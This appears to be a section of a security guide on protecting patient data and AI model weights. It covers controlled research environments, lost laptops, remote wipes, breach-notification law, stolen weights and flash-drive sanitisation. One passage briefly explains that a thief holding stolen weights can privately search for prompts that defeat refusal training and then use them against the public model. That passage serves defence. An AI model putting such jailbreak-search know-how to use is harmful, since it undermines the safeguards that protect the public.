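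The owner can mark a dataset by adding a few different invented patients to each recipient's copy. If one of them turns up in a leaked file, the owner knows whose copy it was. But two recipients can find the invented patients by comparing their files, and a leak of only a few hundred records may not include any of them.

In a controlled research environment, the data stays on servers run by its owner or by an organisation the owner trusts. Researchers log in remotely and work on a desktop with no internet access and no way to copy files out. Staff bring in the programs researchers need and check results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing medical records, is stricter. Researchers write their programs using invented data, and the system runs those programs on the real records, which the researchers never see.

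| | Sending a copy | Controlled environment |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computing power | Whatever the recipient has | Whatever the owner provides |
| Ending access | The recipient has to delete every copy | The owner closes the account |
| Removing a patient who withdraws | Every recipient has to do it | The owner does it once |
| Likely leaks | Lost, stolen or shared files | Photographs of the screen, or revealing results |
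| Work for the owner | Mostly before delivery | Continues throughout the project |

Checking results takes skill because tables that look harmless separately can reveal personal information when compared. Suppose a researcher asks to release a table showing that 12 patients on a ward have HIV, and later another that leaves out patients over 90 and shows 11. If the ward had only one patient over 90, anyone who subtracts one figure from the other learns that person's diagnosis. Staff therefore have to compare new results with those they have already released, and many environments do not release very small counts at all.

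A trained model is even harder to check, because someone can hide records in its weights. An adapter of a few hundred megabytes could hold all 50,000 patient notes from the earlier examples. An honest researcher's adapter may also have memorised some of the notes. It is safer to keep the adapter inside the environment and let people send it questions, with limits on how much text it can return. If the adapter has to leave, staff should handle it as carefully as the notes.

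Many research environments lack the graphics processors for training a large model. A hospital could bring in an open model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tune it on a single rented server. Training a frontier model this way is rarely practical, because the developer would have to move its secret weights and most of its computing to the hospital.

A controlled environment is probably not worth the delay for public text, or for records that would do little harm if they leaked, so the owner can send a copy. It is usually worth the delay for detailed patient notes, because even a trustworthy partner can lose a laptop.

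## When a device is lost, and how a copy is destroyed

When a laptop is lost, its owner has to revoke its access to other systems and work out whether anyone can read what was on it. Even if no device is lost, someone has to destroy the copy of the weights or training data once the work is finished, which is harder on a modern drive than most people expect.

### The first hours

The security team should first cut off the laptop's access to other systems, because this takes minutes and doesn't require knowing who has it. A work laptop usually holds saved passwords, keys to the company's servers and browser sessions that are still logged in. Changing the engineer's password doesn't always end those sessions, so the team has to end them separately. It then has to check the logs for anything the engineer's accounts did after the loss. If the laptop held a private key for signing models, the team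 also has to tell recipients to stop trusting that key, because a thief could use it to sign altered weights.

The register of copies shows which approved files were on the laptop, and a recent backup may show the rest. The company's management software should have recorded whether the disk was encrypted and when Windows was last updated. What a thief could read depends mostly on how the laptop was when it disappeared:

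| State of the laptop | What the owner should assume |
|---|---|
| Off or hibernated, with a strong startup PIN | Nobody can read the disk without the PIN or the recovery key |
| Off or hibernated, with the TPM alone | A casual thief cannot read the disk, but a skilled one may |
| Asleep or locked | A casual thief cannot read the disk, but a skilled one may, even if it has a PIN |
| Open and logged in | Whoever took it can read everything the user could |

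The team should also ask where the recovery key was and who has looked it up recently, since a thief who finds a printed key in the laptop bag can read the disk even if the laptop was shut down. The engineer on the train had left the laptop asleep, so the company should assume that a skilled thief could read both the patient notes and the model.

All this depends on the engineer reporting the loss. Someone who loses a laptop on Friday evening and searches for it until Monday morning gives a thief about 60 hours with any open sessions. Employees will report losses later if the company punishes people for losing laptops.

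### What a remote wipe can reach

Management software lets an administrator lock or wipe a lost laptop. The command waits on a server until the laptop next connects to the internet, and then the laptop carries it out. A wipe normally destroys the disk key or resets the machine to its factory state.

A remote wipe command works against a thief who connects the laptop to a network to use it. Someone who wants the data will keep the laptop offline or take out the disk. A portable drive has no internet connection of its own, so it cannot receive the command.

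In June 2026 the American law firm Wilson Sonsini suggested remote wiping as one precaution against YellowKey, a flaw that let attackers open BitLocker disks through Windows' recovery environment. Remote wiping would probably do little against this attack, because the attacker never starts the normal Windows installation that would receive the wipe command.

Even a confirmed wipe doesn't prove the data is safe. Copying the engineer's 16 GB model takes 35 seconds at 460 megabytes a second, so a thief could have finished copying it before the wipe command arrived.

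### What revoking a key can undo

If the key to a file is on a server, the owner can tell the server to stop releasing it. A drive that nobody has opened yet then stays unreadable. But suppose a partner's laptop fetched the key, decrypted the weights and saved a readable copy before the owner revoked the key. The server will refuse the laptop's next request, but the saved copy still works, and so does the key if the partner's software kept it.

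The server's log is therefore worth checking early. If the server never released the key to that laptop, and nobody else who had the key has leaked it, the weights are still encrypted.

An owner cannot revoke a passphrase at all, since changing it on the copy in the office has no effect on the lost drive.

### When encryption removes the duty to notify

Losing personal data usually creates a legal duty to report the loss, but encryption can remove that duty. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high, but explicitly exempts data that the organisation had made unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encryption. Article 33 has no such exemption, but losing a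 well-encrypted drive usually poses little risk if there is another copy of the data. If the drive held the only copy of a patient's records, the loss can harm the patient even though no thief can read them.

US health-data rules under the HIPAA law require notification only for "unsecured" information. Encrypted records count as secured if the encryption meets the government's guidance and nobody has obtained the key. Otherwise, a hospital has to tell each patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must also tell the Department of Health and Human Services within that time. It must tell the local media by the same deadline if more than 500 of those affected live in one state. An AI company working on a hospital's records normally has to tell the hospital, which then tells the patients.

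HHS advises keeping the means of decryption on a separate device from the data. A laptop that relies on the TPM alone arguably doesn't do this, since the chip that releases the key is in the same case as the disk. The company that lost the sleeping laptop would have an even weaker claim to have followed the advice, because the key was already in memory. It could still try to show, through a documented risk assessment, a low probability that anyone had read the notes.

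Many companies had told nobody about a lost laptop because BitLocker was on. Wilson Sonsini advised organisations to look again at such losses, including ones from before the YellowKey flaw became public on 12 May 2026, because someone may now be able to decrypt the data. The European Data Protection Board similarly says in its guidelines on breaches that an organisation may have to notify after all if a vulnerability in the encryption software comes to light later.

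The law firm's warning covers every lost laptop with Windows 11, which seems too broad. A startup PIN stops the published attack, so a company can reasonably reopen only the cases where the laptop used the TPM alone. It is less clear how far American law requires a company to give notice of an old loss because of a new flaw, and a company with several such laptops will need a lawyer.

Wilson Sonsini also notes that a cyber insurer may look into whether a company broke its policy's conditions if the company named BitLocker as its main protection when it applied and then ignored the available fixes.

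### Two penalties for unencrypted devices

HHS fined the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas $4,348,000 over three losses in 2012 and 2013. A thief took an unencrypted laptop from an employee's home, and it held records of about 29,000 people. A trainee and a visiting researcher each lost an unencrypted memory stick, and the two sticks together held records of nearly 6,000 more people. An administrative judge upheld the fine.

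In January 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the fine. The rule required the hospital to have a mechanism for encrypting records, and the court found that it had one, even though these three people had not used it. The court also held that losing records counts as disclosing them only if the government can show that someone outside the hospital received them. HHS had declined to fine other hospitals for similar losses, and it conceded during the appeal that it could not defend a fine above $450,000.

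The ruling makes large fines harder to sustain in the three southern states the court covers, but it does not change the duty to notify patients. Most organisations settle anyway. Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, agreed to pay $1.04 million in 2020 after a thief took an employee's unencrypted laptop with data on 20,431 patients. Because it settled, no court reviewed the amount.

### Stolen weights and the law

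No general law requires a developer to warn the public when someone steals a model, although a dangerous model without safeguards could harm far more people than a lost set of patient notes. In the United States, the laws in California and New York come closest, but both apply only above a very high threshold.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Taking a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer would not have to report that a spy agency had secretly copied an unreleased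 model from a laptop if the theft hurt no one. If someone later died because of the theft, the developer might never find out.

The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The Boston company's model, at 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, would be far below that. Even a reported theft might stay secret, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), state legislators and the governor will see them instead, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names.

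In 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that went further. It covered theft, unauthorised access and even "inadvertent release" of weights if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That could have included leaving an unreleased model on a train. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed a narrower version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's condition of death or injury but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

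Enforcement in New York starts in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The penalties also apply to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which must describe how it secures unreleased weights. A developer that promised to keep weights off laptops and then lost a laptop containing them could therefore be fined for the loss, even if it had no duty to report it.

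The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter. Developers who sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code counts the theft of weights as such a breach. This is the sensible approach, because a government can do more about a stolen model if it learns of the theft before anyone has died.

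### What a developer can still do

A developer can't disable stolen weights by training a new model, the way a person can disable a leaked password by choosing a new one. The stolen model works as well as it did before, and the developer's remaining options depend on who has the weights.

If the files appear online, the developer can ask websites to remove them. This slows the spread, though Meta's experience with LLaMA suggests that it won't stop it. The developer can also read any mark in the weights to find out whose copy leaked. If a state probably has the weights, publicity achieves less, and the developer should tell its own government even if no law requires it.

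The developer should also protect people from the model's abilities. If the stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, the developer can use its own copy to look for flaws in widely used programs and report them before the thief exploits them. The developer should also strengthen the safeguards on its public service, because someone with the weights can privately test millions of prompts, find ones that defeat the model's refusal training, and try them on the public version.

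### Why deleted files survive on flash storage

Most portable drives and laptops use flash memory, which cannot overwrite data in place as older magnetic disks do. The drive's controller writes the new data somewhere else, marks the old location as out of date and erases it later. It also spreads data around the drive, because each cell wears out after a limited number of writes. A user who overwrites a weight file with zeros may therefore leave the weights intact in cells that the computer can no longer address.

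In 2011, Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tested ways of erasing solid-state drives and published the results in *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. When they overwrote single files and then read the memory chips directly, they found between 4 and 75 per cent of the files' contents still there. Overwriting an entire drive twice usually worked, but not always. The drives' built-in erase commands worked when manufacturers had implemented them properly, but one drive reported success and had erased nothing. Newer drives may do better, but an owner still cannot see what data the controller has left on the chips.

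The US standard for erasing storage is NIST's SP 800-88, and its second revision came out in September 2025. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, set out three levels of erasure:

- **Clear** protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal connection, for instance by overwriting everything the computer can address.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but may leave the drive usable. It relies on special commands that reach areas a computer cannot normally write to.
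- **Destroy** also makes recovery infeasible for a laboratory, and nobody can use the drive again.

The draft advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, which adds very little protection. In the final version, NIST leaves the details of most techniques to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, but keeps its own guidance on cryptographic erasure.

### How cryptographic erasure works

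Cryptographic erasure destroys the encryption key instead of the data. If the owner encrypted 1.56 TB of weights with a 32-byte key and destroys every copy of that key, the weights become as unreadable to the owner as to a thief who never had the key. The erasure takes a fraction of a second, whatever the drive's size.

Destroying a key can make a copy unreadable even when the owner no longer has the drive. If a sender encrypted a model only to a recipient's public key and the courier loses the drive, the recipient can destroy the private key. Nobody can then open the lost copy unless a quantum computer one day recovers the private key from the public one.

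The method works only if encryption was on before the sensitive data reached the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule the method out if the owner turned encryption on later or does not know which came first. The encryption must also be strong, and on some self-encrypting drives it turned out to be weak.

Every copy of the key must be destroyed, and this is the hardest condition to meet. A BitLocker recovery key may be in a Microsoft account, in the employer's directory and on a sheet of paper. An engineer may have wrapped a file's data key for a second hardware token and forgotten about it. Software encryption often stores its wrapped keys on the drive, so on flash memory an old copy of a key can survive deletion just as an old file can. Someone who recovers that copy and knows its passphrase can open the drive.

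For these reasons, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend combining cryptographic erasure of software-encrypted drives with another method, unless the owner is sure about the keys. They accept cryptographic erasure as a quick way to wipe a lost phone. But the owner of a lost device cannot add a second method, so it is important to know in advance where all the keys are.

### When to destroy the drive

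The draft of Revision 2 does not require physical destruction for any particular kind of data, but it says that destruction is sometimes the only option. A broken drive may not respond to erase commands, and some kinds of storage have no reliable erase command. Destruction is also often the simplest and cheapest choice for a drive that nobody plans to reuse.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that a laboratory may still be able to read parts of a drive that has been bent, cut or shot through. They also advise against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because modern storage is so dense. That leaves burning the drive, melting it or breaking it down into its constituent materials.

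Some arithmetic shows why density matters. The NSA requires shredders for classified solid-state drives to cut them into pieces no more than 2 millimetres across. In 2022 the chipmaker Micron announced flash memory that stores 14.6 gigabits per square millimetre, so one piece of a chip could hold:

2 × 2 × 14.6 ÷ 8 = 7.3 GB

A drive spreads a model over many chips, so a piece of the drive would contain only scattered parts of it. Reading those parts would be extremely difficult, if it is possible at all. But a 4-kilobyte patient note can fit within a single part.

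### Retiring a 4 TB drive

Suppose a 4 TB solid-state drive once held the unencrypted weights of an unreleased 70-billion-parameter model. An engineer later deleted the 140 GB of weights and turned on BitLocker. The company now wants to dispose of the drive.

Destroying the BitLocker key is not enough, because the weights were written to the drive before BitLocker was turned on. BitLocker can also be set to encrypt only used space, which would have left the deleted weights readable in the free space.

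Overwriting the whole drive at 460 megabytes a second takes about two hours and 25 minutes. But the drive contains more flash memory than the computer can address, because the controller needs spare cells. If it has 4,398 GB (4 TiB), a plausible amount for a drive this size, the overwrite can miss up to 398 GB, which is enough to hold two complete copies of the model.

The next option is the drive's own sanitise command, which should erase the spare cells too. Many USB adapters do not pass this command on, so the company may need to plug the drive directly into a computer. If the drive has always encrypted its contents internally, the command can also destroy the internal key, which works even though the engineer never set a password. The company should use both methods if the drive offers them.

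After wiping a drive, the company should read back a random sample of its sectors. If old data remained in 1 per cent of the sectors, a sample of 500 would have a 0.99<sup>500</sup> chance of missing it, or about 0.7 per cent. The check cannot reach the drive's spare cells, so the company still has to trust the manufacturer that those have been erased.

Erasing the drive is enough if it is staying in the company for equally sensitive work. If it is leaving, the company should erase it and then destroy it, because a used drive is worth a few hundred dollars at most and the model cost far more. The company should also destroy a faulty drive and pay for the replacement itself, rather than exchange the drive under warranty. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a drive exchanged under warranty as out of the owner's control, and a drive that has stopped working cannot be erased first.

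Whoever destroys the drive should update the register of copies with the drive's serial number, the method, the date and the names of those present. A company that hires a contractor should send someone to watch. Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to remove old equipment, and some of it ended up in an online auction with customers' data still on it. Inventive HQ's *How to Choose a Media Sanitization Method Using NIST 800-88* says the US financial regulator fined the bank $35 million for this in 2022. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.
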